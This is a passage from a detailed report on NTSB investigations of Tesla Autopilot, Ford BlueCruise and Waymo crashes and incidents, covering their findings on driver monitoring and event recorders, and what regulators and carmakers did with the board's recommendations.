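H-20-9 has a weaker connection to the crash. Apple had no policy against using phones while driving, and Huang was playing on a company phone. But he was commuting in his own car, and a written rule probably would not have stopped him. Uber had such a rule, and its operator in Tempe streamed a television programme anyway. The board's evidence from company fleets suggests that bans work best when employers check phone records and punish violations.

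Jennifer Homendy, a board member, wrote a concurring statement that the other four members joined. She accused NHTSA of ignoring Level 2 systems already on the road while focusing on voluntary standards for higher levels of automation. Recalls were important, she wrote, but NHTSA could order one only after someone had identified a problem, often after people had died. She also criticised the department's latest policy on automated vehicles for putting innovation ahead of safety.

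Homendy's point about recalls is true of how NHTSA had used its powers, but less true of what those powers allowed. NHTSA's guidance allowed it to act on a foreseeable risk before anyone was hurt, so the board could ask it to do that in recommendation H-20-2.

### The family's lawsuit

Huang's family sued Tesla in Santa Clara County Superior Court. They argued that Tesla's advertising had led him to reasonably believe the car was safer than a human-driven one. They also argued that a car should not leave a marked lane and accelerate by itself.

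The family could have used the facts that investigators gathered in court, but those facts would have helped both sides. The Carlog supports the claim about how the car behaved, but Huang's text message of 19 March makes it harder to argue that he believed Autopilot was safe at that junction.

Tesla settled the case in April 2024, just before the trial was due to begin, and the terms are confidential.

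## Other NTSB cases: Culver City, Delray Beach, Ford BlueCruise and Waymo

Besides the Williston and Mountain View crashes, the NTSB investigated Autopilot crashes in Culver City, California, where a Tesla ran into a fire truck in January 2018, and Delray Beach, Florida, where another went under a trailer in March 2019. The board later investigated two fatal 2024 crashes involving Fords that used a camera to check where the driver was looking, a method it had pointed to in its Williston report. In 2026 it opened an inquiry into Waymo's robotaxis, which have nobody at the wheel.

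### Culver City: a parked fire truck

At about 8:40 a.m. on 22 January 2018, a 2014 Tesla Model S was in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 with Autopilot on. According to the NTSB's *Car with automated vehicle controls crashes into fire truck*, a fire truck stood diagonally across the lane because of an earlier crash on the other side of the motorway. The Tesla was following a large SUV or pickup, which changed lanes just before reaching the fire truck. Fortune (2019) reported that the Tesla then sped up and hit the fire truck at 31 mph. Nobody was hurt.

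Engineers call this a "cut-out", in which the vehicle ahead moves aside and reveals a stationary one. The Model X manual warned about this situation.

Autopilot was on for the last 13 minutes 48 seconds of the trip, and the driver had his hands on the wheel for 51 seconds of that time, about 6%, according to FenderBender (2019). The car alerted him to put his hands back on the wheel. E&E News' *Feds* reported that the board found he never saw the fire truck. The board also found that the radio, a bagel and coffee, and possibly a phone had distracted him.

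The board published its conclusions in a short-form report, *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. ISHN's summary says the crash resulted from the driver's inattention, his overreliance on the system and his use of it against Tesla's guidance, coupled with a design that let him disengage from driving. At Williston, the board had listed Autopilot's design only as a contributing factor. In September 2019, five months before the Mountain View report, it listed the design alongside the driver's conduct. It still faulted the design for letting the driver's attention lapse rather than for failing to detect the fire truck.

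### Delray Beach: Williston again

At 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. The truck driver was pulling out of a farm to turn left across the Tesla's lanes. The car went under the trailer, and its 50-year-old driver died.

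| | Williston, May 2016 | Delray Beach, March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 2015 Model S | 2018 Model 3 |
| Road | Divided highway with driveways and crossings | Divided highway with a private driveway at the site |
| Truck's movement | Turned left from the oncoming lanes | Pulled out of the driveway to turn left |
| Impact | Right side of the trailer, shearing off the car's roof | Left side of the trailer, shearing off the car's roof |
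| Distance the car went on | About 910 feet | About 1,600 feet |
| Time since the driver last switched Autopilot on | Almost 6 minutes | About 10 seconds |
| Hands on the wheel | Detected for 3 seconds in those 6 minutes | Not detected for almost 8 seconds before impact |
| Probable cause | The truck driver's failure to yield, and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance | The same |
| Contributing factors | Autopilot's design, which permitted prolonged disengagement and use against Tesla's guidance | Autopilot's design, which permitted disengagement; Tesla's failure to limit it to the conditions it was designed for; NHTSA's failure to develop a way of verifying safeguards |

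The Autopilot timings for Delray Beach come from the board's preliminary report of May 2019, as described in Overdrive's *Tesla sedan's Autopilot system was active at time of fatal crash*. The distance comes from Heavy Duty Trucking, and the causes are the board's adopted findings.

The crashes differ mainly in how long the drivers had been using Autopilot. The Williston driver had used it for 37 minutes on his last trip, with his hands almost always off the wheel, so it was reasonable to infer that he relied on it too much. The Delray Beach driver had used it for only ten seconds before the crash, which was too short for complacency to build up. If he trusted Autopilot too much, he had brought the habit from earlier drives, but his behavior in those ten seconds would also fit an ordinary lapse of attention.

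Quicker hands-on-wheel warnings would probably not have saved the Delray Beach driver. Even Tesla's stricter timings from June 2018 allowed a driver to go 10 seconds at 90 mph without the car detecting hands on the wheel. Restricting where Autopilot worked might have saved him, because he was on a road where trucks could cross the car's path. The crash is therefore better evidence for the board's request to limit Autopilot to suitable roads (H-17-41) than for its request to monitor drivers better (H-17-42).

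This also explains why the board included NHTSA in its statement of cause. In September 2017 it had asked NHTSA for a way to verify that manufacturers set such limits (H-17-38). Eighteen months later, a second Tesla driver died under a crossing trailer on a similar kind of road. The board then said NHTSA contributed to the crash by failing "to develop a method of verifying manufacturers' incorporation of acceptable system safeguards". This nearly repeats the recommendation, and the contributing factor about Tesla likewise repeats H-17-41.

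The causal link to NHTSA depends on several steps, each plausible but uncertain. A verification method would have helped only if NHTSA had used it, Tesla had then blocked Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, and the driver had paid more attention while steering for himself. But the board had described the missing safeguard before the crash, so it would be unfair to accuse it of hindsight.

The board criticised NHTSA at length in its Mountain View report but did not name the agency in the probable cause statement. A likely reason is that Huang was on a motorway, where Tesla intended drivers to use Autopilot, so restricting Autopilot to the roads it was designed for would not have helped him.

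### Ford BlueCruise: a camera on the driver

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system with a hands-free mode. Ford allows this mode only on certain motorways that it has mapped in detail. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds, the car shows a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver keeps looking away, the alerts become more urgent and the car eventually brakes to 6 mph or a stop.

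Ford had thus adopted versions of both safeguards that the board requested from Tesla and five other manufacturers in 2017. The board had not addressed those requests to Ford, which sold no Level 2 cars at the time. The two crashes in 2024 tested these safeguards. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), adopted on 31 March 2026, both happened on approved roads in hands-free mode. In both crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away.

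On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. His blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment, but the board could not establish why he had stopped. The road was lit and straight, with a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Shortly before the crash, another driver had come up behind the Honda and changed lanes in time.

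The Ford driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1 and the road for 0.2. The monitoring software classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, because any glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds restarted its five-second countdown.

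Such glances are too short to be much use on an empty road at night. The NTSB cites an experiment in which people watched brief driving clips, only 1% of which contained a hazard (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022). The viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time.

BlueCruise had warned the driver twice, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. At the second warning he was still about 880 feet from the Honda, and an attentive driver could have stopped in about 490 feet, under the assumptions used above for Williston. The warnings did not escalate, so he evidently looked up and then went back to the screen. A brief glance was enough to stop BlueCruise's warnings in San Antonio, much as a brief touch of the wheel had been enough to silence Autopilot at Williston.

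The other crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, in a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A 23-year-old woman's Mach-E was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone when it hit a Hyundai. The Hyundai's driver had apparently stopped to help the driver of a disabled Toyota, and both men died. The board estimated the woman's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, roughly twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. Prosecutors later charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case still had no trial date in March 2026, according to Newsday.

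The software recorded her gaze as on the windshield throughout the last five seconds. But one still image, saved by the camera two seconds before impact, shows her left hand holding a dark, rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had a man sit in the same position in an identical car and look at a phone held there. The software classed his gaze as "Front Windshield" every time, because the camera sits below the phone and cannot capture what blocks the driver's view. The board, which never had access to her phone, concluded that she could have used one this way without triggering an alert, and that she probably did.

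The driver in the Philadelphia crash was drunk and speeding as well as distracted, so that crash is weaker evidence than the San Antonio crash of how well the camera system works. Ford did not design the system to detect impairment.

### Why the Fords did not brake

Above 65 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control does not respond to a stationary vehicle unless its sensors have previously detected it moving. Ford designed it this way to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual gives general warnings about the cruise control but does not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars, but it requires strong agreement between radar and camera. Ford told the board that it did not expect current systems to brake for a stationary vehicle at night at motorway speed.

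Data from the Philadelphia crash show that the car's sensors were tracking another car that had swerved around the stopped vehicles, and that they did not detect the Hyundai until 0.4 seconds before impact. The system gave that detection a confidence of 0, on a scale where emergency braking requires 5.

Investigators got this from a module that recorded only the last two seconds before the crash, too little to determine whether the swerving car had hidden the Hyundai from the driver. In San Antonio, the same type of module recorded nothing about the crash, and the board could not find out why. Police read the standard recorders in both cars, but only Ford could retrieve and decrypt the automation data, and it needed a special tool from a supplier to read the driver-monitoring module. The board wrote that without Ford's help, neither it nor the police could have established that BlueCruise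 was on. NTSB records list Ford and the San Antonio police as the parties to that investigation.

### What the board blamed in 2026

The board listed the driver's role first in both probable cause statements. In San Antonio, it cited the driver's failure to respond because he was distracted, likely by the navigation system, as a result of overreliance on BlueCruise. In Philadelphia, it cited impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, likely by a phone, stemming from overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it.

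For San Antonio, the board listed as a contributing factor the inability of Ford's system "to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle ahead". It had left comparable failures out of its statements on Williston, Tempe and Mountain View. The board did not explain the change, and it found that the situation was probably beyond the capabilities of the Fords' systems. One possible reason for the change is that a standard now exists. A 2024 NHTSA rule, which applies to most new cars from September 2029, requires emergency braking to avoid stationary vehicles at up to 62 mph and to activate at up to about 90 mph, including at night.

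In the Philadelphia case, the board faulted Ford for not integrating its speed control properly with BlueCruise. The car had a cruise control feature that could follow the speed limit, but BlueCruise worked without it, and drivers could set the feature to allow up to 20 mph over the limit.

Neither statement mentions the weaknesses of the driver-monitoring camera, although the board devoted several findings to them and had listed ineffective monitoring as a contributing factor in the Mountain View crash. The statements are therefore a poor guide to what the investigation learned, and the findings and six new recommendations are a better one. The NTSB (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Transportation about the findings and recommendations on 14 April.

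| Recipient | What the board asked for |
|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer of crashes that it must report to NHTSA |
| NHTSA | Require new Level 2 cars to record data on the automation, including its availability, driver alerts and faults |
| NHTSA | Require driver monitoring that warns about repeated short glances away, distinguishes the road from an object held in front of it, and alerts drivers soon enough to minimise time with eyes off the road |
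| Department of Transportation | Issue comprehensive guidelines on Level 2 systems, covering maximum speeds, misuse, the safety features that must be on, and designs that keep drivers engaged |
| Ford | Make the same three improvements to driver monitoring in new vehicles |
| Ford | In new vehicles, require emergency braking to be on during BlueCruise, and set speed tolerances that prevent excessive speeding |

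In 2017 the board had let manufacturers choose how to monitor drivers. Now it could specify how the monitoring should behave, because it had data on how a camera system fails and a benchmark from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme. To earn Euro NCAP's top ratings, a car must warn a driver who looks away for more than 3 seconds, or for a total of 10 seconds out of 30. Only a 2-second look at the road resets the count.

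It is uncertain whether these rules would have prevented the San Antonio crash. The board calculated that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. This seems slightly high, because the warning 29 seconds before the crash came at the end of a long look away that mostly fell outside that period, but he must have looked away for at least 10 seconds. If he looked at the road for two seconds between the warnings, the European count would have restarted, and an extra alert might have come too late. He had also looked back at the screen after a chime that came early enough. A system that kept warning him until he had watched the road for two seconds would have given him a better chance of noticing the Honda.

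The board also recommended designs that keep drivers involved. Some Level 2 systems, for example, share the steering with the driver and hold the lane less precisely. Drivers notice the imperfection and stay more engaged. This works only with hands on the wheel, which conflicts with the main attraction of hands-free driving.

### Waymo and the school buses

In January 2026 the NTSB began investigating how robotaxis from Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, behave around school buses that have stopped for children, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about two dozen times when the cars did not fully slow or stop. None involved a collision, and Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said he was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

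The board has published only preliminary information on these incidents. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), released on 3 March, describes a Waymo Jaguar passing a school bus in Austin on the morning of 12 January. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended.

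Investigators reported that a remote assistance error had let the car pass the school bus. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), presents this as the board's conclusion, but a preliminary report does not determine a cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the autonomous-vehicle safety specialist Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028.

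In the Tesla, Uber and Ford crashes, the board could fault a person at the wheel who should have been watching the road. Waymo's passengers have no such duty, and the nearest equivalent is a remote assistant, who may be in another state and see only what the car transmits. If the board reasons as it did at Tempe, it could list the assistant's mistake first and Waymo's procedures among the contributing factors. But one person's error on 12 January cannot explain the other incidents unless remote assistants made similar errors in those. The board would also need to find out why the car depended on a person to deal with a bus that was displaying its stop signals.

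Because the failures were repeated, investigators can compare many incidents and look for what the cars had in common, without waiting for someone to be hurt. After the Tesla crashes, they had to work out from one damaged car whether a failure was a fluke.

Waymo has been changing its cars, which complicates the inquiry. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after a Waymo car passed a school bus in Atlanta. In December Waymo issued a recall after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student* reported that the passes continued despite several attempts to stop them. The NTSB has since added an incident on 25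 March to its inquiry, according to Talk1370.

Tesla and Uber also revised their software before the board finished its investigations, but in the Waymo case the same behaviour recurred after the company tried to correct it. Investigators therefore need to know which software version each car was running. If they can find out, they can treat each failed correction as evidence that Waymo's previous diagnosis was wrong or incomplete.

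The board is separately investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. The child reported minor injuries. According to the board's preliminary account, reported by the Santa Monica Daily Press, a remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles, according to its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

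### What a handful of crashes can establish

One well-recorded crash can be enough to establish how a system fails. A 0.2-second glance that resets BlueCruise's timer in one car will reset it in every car with the same software. Investigators could confirm the phone problem with an undamaged car and a volunteer. A few cases can also reveal a recurring weakness. Autopilot failed to stop for a crossing truck in two crashes nearly three years apart, and cars from two manufacturers drove into stationary obstacles without braking.

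The cases are much weaker evidence of how drivers usually behave. The NTSB notes that each of its earlier Level 2 investigations found inattention or distraction due to overreliance. But when a Level 2 system makes a mistake, an attentive driver normally corrects it, so there is no crash for the board to investigate. The crashes it does investigate will mostly involve inattentive drivers, whether such drivers are common or rare.

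For the same reason, the two Ford crashes do not show that cameras are no better than torque sensors. The board investigates only crashes that happen, so its cases leave out any that cameras prevented.

The board's cases also cannot provide a crash rate, which requires a count of all crashes and the miles driven. According to Fortune, Tesla argued after Culver City that its customers had driven billions of miles on Autopilot and that its quarterly data showed they were safer than drivers without assistance. The board's investigations cannot refute that, but the comparison is fair only if it accounts for where people use Autopilot, since motorways have fewer crashes per mile than other roads.

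The number of crashes each company reports to NHTSA depends heavily on how well it detects them. Since 2021, the agency has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439, about 85% of the total, and Ford had reported 35. Tesla learned of most of its crashes from data its cars transmitted. Ford's cars did not transmit whether the airbags had deployed, and the company learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB a month after it happened.

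The NTSB cites a study by Cicchino (2024) for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that comes closer to a fair comparison. It compared Nissan and BMW cars that had Level 2 systems to the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. After adjusting for factors such as headlight quality, it found that the cars with Level 2 did not have a lower crash rate. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the result may not apply to newer systems like BlueCruise.

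To find out how common overreliance is, researchers have to study drivers who have not crashed. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers. Between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving.

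## What became of the recommendations

The table lists the main recommendations from the three investigations, with the last known NTSB status or closing date for each. "Superseded" means the board replaced a recommendation with a newer one, as it did with several on 31 March 2026, when it adopted its report on the Ford BlueCruise crashes.

| Recommendation | Recipient | Response | Last known status |
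|---|---|---|---|
| H-17-37: define the data needed after a crash | Department of Transportation | No reply by February 2020; NHTSA answered for it that June | Closed, Unacceptable Response/Superseded (March 2026) |
| H-17-38: verify that makers limit Level 2 systems to suitable conditions | NHTSA | Refused | Open, Unacceptable Response (August 2018, repeated February 2020) |
| H-17-39: use those data as a benchmark for new cars | NHTSA | Preferred voluntary industry standards | Closed, Unacceptable Response/Superseded (March 2026) |
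| H-17-40: require reports of crashes and mileage | NHTSA | Ordered crash reports in 2021, but not mileage | Closed, Unacceptable Response/Superseded (March 2026) |
| H-17-41 and -42: limit where the systems work; monitor drivers better | Six carmakers | Five replied; Tesla did not | For Tesla: Open, Unacceptable Response (February 2020) |
| H-19-47 and -48: require safety reports from test programmes, and evaluate them | NHTSA | Reports stayed voluntary | No closing date listed (August 2026) |
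| H-19-49 and -50: require applications for testing, and have experts review them | Arizona | Kept a system without permits | No closing date listed (August 2026) |
| H-19-51: encourage other states to do the same | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Issued new testing guidelines for states in 2020 | Closed (December 2020) |
| H-19-52: complete a safety management system | Uber's Advanced Technologies Group | Began one, then sold the unit | Closed (April 2024) |
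| H-20-1: test emergency braking against more kinds of obstacle | NHTSA | Said it was researching new tests | NHTSA requested "Open, Acceptable Response" (June 2020) |
| H-20-2: evaluate Autopilot for defects | NHTSA | Declined in 2020, then opened an investigation in 2021 | No closing date listed (August 2026) |
| H-20-3 and -4: develop a standard for driver monitoring, then require it | NHTSA | Research, and liaison with SAE International | Closed, Acceptable Response/Superseded (March 2026) |

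The closing dates for the Tempe recommendations come from the NTSB's web page *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, which gives dates but no labels. In August 2026 the page did not yet show closures from the previous March, so the board may also have closed some of the other recommendations.

The NTSB's labels for closed recommendations can be misleading. It closed H-20-3 and H-20-4 as "acceptable" because NHTSA was continuing its research, but no American standard for driver monitoring exists, and the NTSB found an "urgent need" for one in the same report. NHTSA (2020) had told the NTSB in June 2020 that two SAE committees were looking at driver monitoring. SAE never answered the companion recommendation, H-20-7, and the NTSB closed it in 2026 as "Unacceptable Action/No Response Received".

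### Tesla's argument about where drivers may use Autopilot

BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Volkswagen and Volvo told the board what they were doing about the two recommendations to carmakers. Tesla never officially replied, although it described its changes to Autopilot when investigators asked during later cases. In October 2021 Jennifer Homendy, by then the board's chair, complained in a letter to Elon Musk that Tesla still had not officially replied, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*.

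Tesla told the NTSB why it did not restrict Autopilot to certain roads. It said that limits on the operational design domain do not apply to Level 2 systems because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". In Tesla's view, Autopilot was safe on both divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive and ready to take control.

This follows fairly naturally from the definition of Level 2. A car with nobody supervising it needs firm limits, because no one would notice if it strayed onto the wrong kind of road. But a Level 2 car has a driver who, if he is watching the road, can see its junctions as well as things that may not be on any map, such as fog or that morning's roadworks.

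The board replied that Tesla's own manual set such limits, that its cars could tell what kind of road they were on, and that SAE's standard describes the operational design domain of Level 2 systems as limited. But the board mainly objected to the assumption that drivers would be attentive. It cited research on how badly people monitor automation and four crashes in which drivers had stopped monitoring it. The board wrote that because the misuse was foreseeable, Tesla had built a system "designed to fail" by relying entirely on drivers to pay attention and choose suitable roads.

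The NTSB's best example was the Delray Beach crash. More than 34 roads and private driveways joined the highway within the surrounding five miles, and the Tesla driver was going 68 mph in a 55 mph zone when a truck pulled out of one of them.

Tesla and the board disagree about whether a company may rely on its customers to follow the manual. The evidence from the crashes favours the board, since Autopilot had let drivers go for minutes without a hand on the wheel. Tesla's argument also gives it more reason to accept the other recommendation, on driver monitoring. If only the driver's attention makes Autopilot safe on an unsuitable road, Tesla has to know whether the driver is paying attention, yet it had told the board that it had no data analysis on how its customers used Autopilot.

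Restricting the roads on which drivers can use these systems is only a partial remedy, though, as the Mountain View crash showed. The American Automobile Association tested four Level 2 cars in 2018 and found that they did best on open motorways but struggled in moderate traffic and where lanes merge or divide. Most could not keep to their lane on motorway bends.

### Cameras and a wider range of roads

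Tesla kept changing how it monitored drivers but ignored the board's letters. Its 2018 update cut the delay before a warning to 10 seconds at 90 mph, but the board noted that a car travels a quarter of a mile in that time. NHTSA had found that drivers have less than 3 seconds to notice the danger and react in most crashes. In one of its studies, people stayed more attentive when prompted after 2 seconds than after 7.

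The delay was still longer at low speeds. Tesla told the board that it had designed its European cars to meet the stricter rule there, so it evidently could warn drivers sooner at those speeds where a regulator required it.

In 2021 Tesla began using the camera inside the car to detect inattention, as BloombergQuint's *Tesla Criticized for Not Responding to Accident Investigators* reported. This was close to what the board had asked for in 2017.

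The same year, Tesla was letting more owners try "Full Self-Driving", a Level 2 system that also steers on city streets. In her October letter, Homendy objected that Tesla was doing this "without first addressing the very design shortcomings" behind three fatal crashes, according to PBS's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*. Tesla had moved closer to the board's position on driver monitoring, but it was expanding where drivers could use its systems when the board wanted limits. Both choices are consistent with Tesla's argument that the driver is responsible everywhere, because on that view better monitoring makes it more reasonable to offer the system everywhere.

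In January 2026 Tesla stopped including Autosteer with new cars in the United States and Canada. Cruise control remained standard, but buyers who wanted automated steering had to pay for Full Self-Driving. This ended Autopilot as a standard feature there but brought H-17-41 no closer to being fulfilled, because Full Self-Driving works on more kinds of road than Autopilot was meant for.

### NHTSA's refusal to check the limits

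NHTSA gave its fullest answer on H-17-38 in the letter of June 2020. It said it saw no practical possibility of a single method that would verify the safeguards on every Level 2 system, for these reasons:

- The conditions a system is designed for include speed, road type, weather, light and traffic, and each would need its own test.
- Systems differ greatly from one maker to another, and a company can change one overnight with a software update.
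- By law, a federal safety standard must be objective and practicable.
- If a system works only on mapped roads, engineers cannot easily test its other limits on a closed track.

NHTSA added that Level 2 systems "inherently rely on a fully attentive driver" to manage the conditions. That is very nearly Tesla's position.

NHTSA's reasons are good arguments against a complete test of every limit, but much weaker ones against a partial test. Inspectors could take a car to an ordinary road with driveways and check whether the system will switch on. A closed track would also work, since a system confined to mapped motorways should not switch on there either. This check would have covered the limit that mattered at Williston and Delray Beach without requiring a standard for rain or low sun. The board had asked for "a method to verify" safeguards, and NHTSA answered as if the board had asked for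 one method covering all of them.

In the same letter, NHTSA asked the board to close H-20-2 as "Reconsidered" and said it had not determined that a defect investigation of Autopilot was warranted, though it opened one fourteen months later.

### The 2021 investigation and the recall

On 13 August 2021 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE21-020, after Teslas on Autopilot had repeatedly hit police cars, fire trucks and other emergency vehicles stopped at incident scenes. The Culver City crash was an early example. On 8 June 2022 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, which covered about 830,000 cars.

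The upgrade also brought NHTSA much closer to the board's position. In *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), the agency reasoned that a driver's misuse of a system does not rule out a defect, particularly if the design makes the misuse foreseeable. The board had asked NHTSA to examine this same issue in recommendation H-20-2.

Tesla sent NHTSA part of its first response by the October 2021 deadline and wanted the agency to keep it secret, PBS reported. Regulators often treat company data as confidential, so the public might not be able to read Tesla's answers. The NTSB had waited four years for those answers and would have published them, but unlike NHTSA, it could not make the company reply.

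In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. The recall notice said that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse by drivers. Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis but agreed to update the software. The update gave drivers more warnings, including on roads with intersections, but still let them use Autosteer there.

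NHTSA closed the engineering analysis in April 2024. It had reviewed 956 crashes and found that foreseeable misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal ones. It called Autopilot's driver monitoring weak for a system that people could use so freely. On the same day, it opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, after 20 crashes in cars that had received the update.

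In a letter to Tesla that May, NHTSA investigators wrote that they could not find a difference between the warnings before and after the recall update, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*. They asked how Tesla had used evidence about human behaviour to test the update, and planned to examine what happened when something covered the cabin camera. Safety specialist Phil Koopman told the magazine that the recall had done little to solve Autopilot's problems and was an attempt to pacify NHTSA.

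Koopman, a critic, had only the letter as evidence, but it supports him at least on the warnings. The letter also shows a weakness in using recalls for this kind of fault. Confirming that new software keeps people attentive requires a study of people using it, whereas a workshop can confirm for itself that it has replaced a cracked part. Tesla sent the update to its fleet before NHTSA had seen such a study.

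NHTSA later investigated newer systems. In October 2025 it opened an investigation of Full Self-Driving covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that the cars had run red lights and broken other traffic laws. When the board met to discuss the Ford crashes in March 2026, NHTSA had three investigations of BlueCruise pending and said it would review the new recommendations, Shepardson reported for Reuters. Ford promised to take them "under serious consideration".

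There was still no federal standard for Level 2 systems. Michael Graham, the board's vice chairman, said at that meeting that each company's version could therefore vary greatly, according to WDBO's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel*. NHTSA was much more willing to investigate than in 2017, but it still handled Level 2 systems one defect case at a time.

### Crash reports without mileage

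In June 2021 NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems and requires both manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. The order met part of recommendation H-17-40. Before it, NHTSA had learned of many such crashes from news reports or complaints.

The order does not require anyone to report how many miles drivers travel with a Level 2 system on, although the board had also asked for that. Without mileage, crash counts can make the brand with the higher crash rate look safer. Suppose drivers of brand A travel 500 million miles with the system on and have 100 crashes, while drivers of brand B travel 50 million miles and have 20. Brand A has five times as many crashes but half the crash rate, at 0.2 per million miles compared with 0.4 for brand B.

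Comparing brands requires complete crash reports as well as mileage. If brand B's cars do not transmit crash data and the company hears of only 5 of its 20 crashes, its reported rate falls to 0.1 per million miles, half that of brand A. Differences in reporting may explain part of the gap between Tesla's crash count and Ford's. The NTSB concluded in 2026 that the database "likely does not reflect the full extent" of Level 2 crashes.

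NHTSA also amended the order in August 2021 and again in 2023. Since a third amendment took effect in June 2025, companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash merely because a vehicle was towed away. They must still report one that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian or cyclist. They now have five days instead of one to file the first report of a serious crash. Removing the towing criterion spares companies some paperwork on minor crashes, but it also means that a drop in the count after mid-2025 would not by itself be evidence of safer cars.

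In 2026 the board closed H-17-40, the 2017 recommendation in which it had requested mileage data, and replaced it with one about what cars should record. None of its six new recommendations mentions miles driven. Researchers would still need that data to calculate a crash rate.

### What the recorders must hold

The board had more reason to press its recommendations on recorded data, because its investigators had needed Tesla, and later Ford, to read the data. The Department of Transportation had not replied to recommendation H-17-37 after more than two years, although the law required a reply within 90 days. NHTSA replied to the two addressed to it in February 2018, saying that voluntary standards were the best course until the industry agreed on what to record.

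In February 2019, NHTSA withdrew its proposal to make event data recorders compulsory because 99.6% of new light vehicles from the 2017 model year already had them. That was reasonable, but the devices still did not have to record whether automation was on.

By June 2020, NHTSA could cite considerable committee work, including SAE's J3197, a standard for what to record before a crash. But J3197 covered only automated driving systems, at Levels 3 to 5, not the Level 2 cars that people were buying. For those cars, NHTSA wrote in its letter that it was "in the process of evaluating [OR RESEARCHING]" what else to record, apparently leaving in a bracketed alternative from a draft.

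The main change to the recorder rule came from Congress, which in 2015 told NHTSA to study how long a recorder should run and then set a suitable period. The agency's final rule, issued in December 2024, lengthens the record before a crash from 5 seconds to 20 and raises the sampling rate from two readings a second to ten. A recorder built to the new rule would have captured Huang's whole drift into the barrier in detail, but the rule would not have required it to record that Autopilot was steering.

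In March 2026 the board asked NHTSA to add data on the automation to the recorder rule. It marked the recommendation "Open, Unacceptable Response" the same day, evidently because it regarded the request as one it had first made nine years earlier.

One advantage of the new recommendation over the old ones is that investigators should be able to read automation data without asking the manufacturer if NHTSA puts that data under the recorder rule. The rule already requires manufacturers to make a tool or method for reading recorder data commercially available.

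### Uber's reforms and the rules for testing

Uber made most of its changes before the board issued its recommendations. When it resumed testing in December 2018, eleven months before the Tempe report, it again put two people in each car and used a system to monitor the operators' attention. In recommendation H-19-52, the board therefore asked Uber only to "complete" a safety management system it had already begun.

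Uber agreed in December 2020 to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, a developer of automated trucks and cars, and completed the sale the following month. The NTSB closed the recommendation in April 2024. Engineers may have taken the lessons to Aurora, but the recommendation was addressed to an organisation that no longer existed under that name, and it put no duty on the buyer.

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB wanted Arizona to have a group of experts review companies' plans for managing the risk of inattentive operators. Arizona has no such review. In 2021 it wrote the main rules from the governor's 2018 order into law, and a company that tests with a driver still needs no permit.

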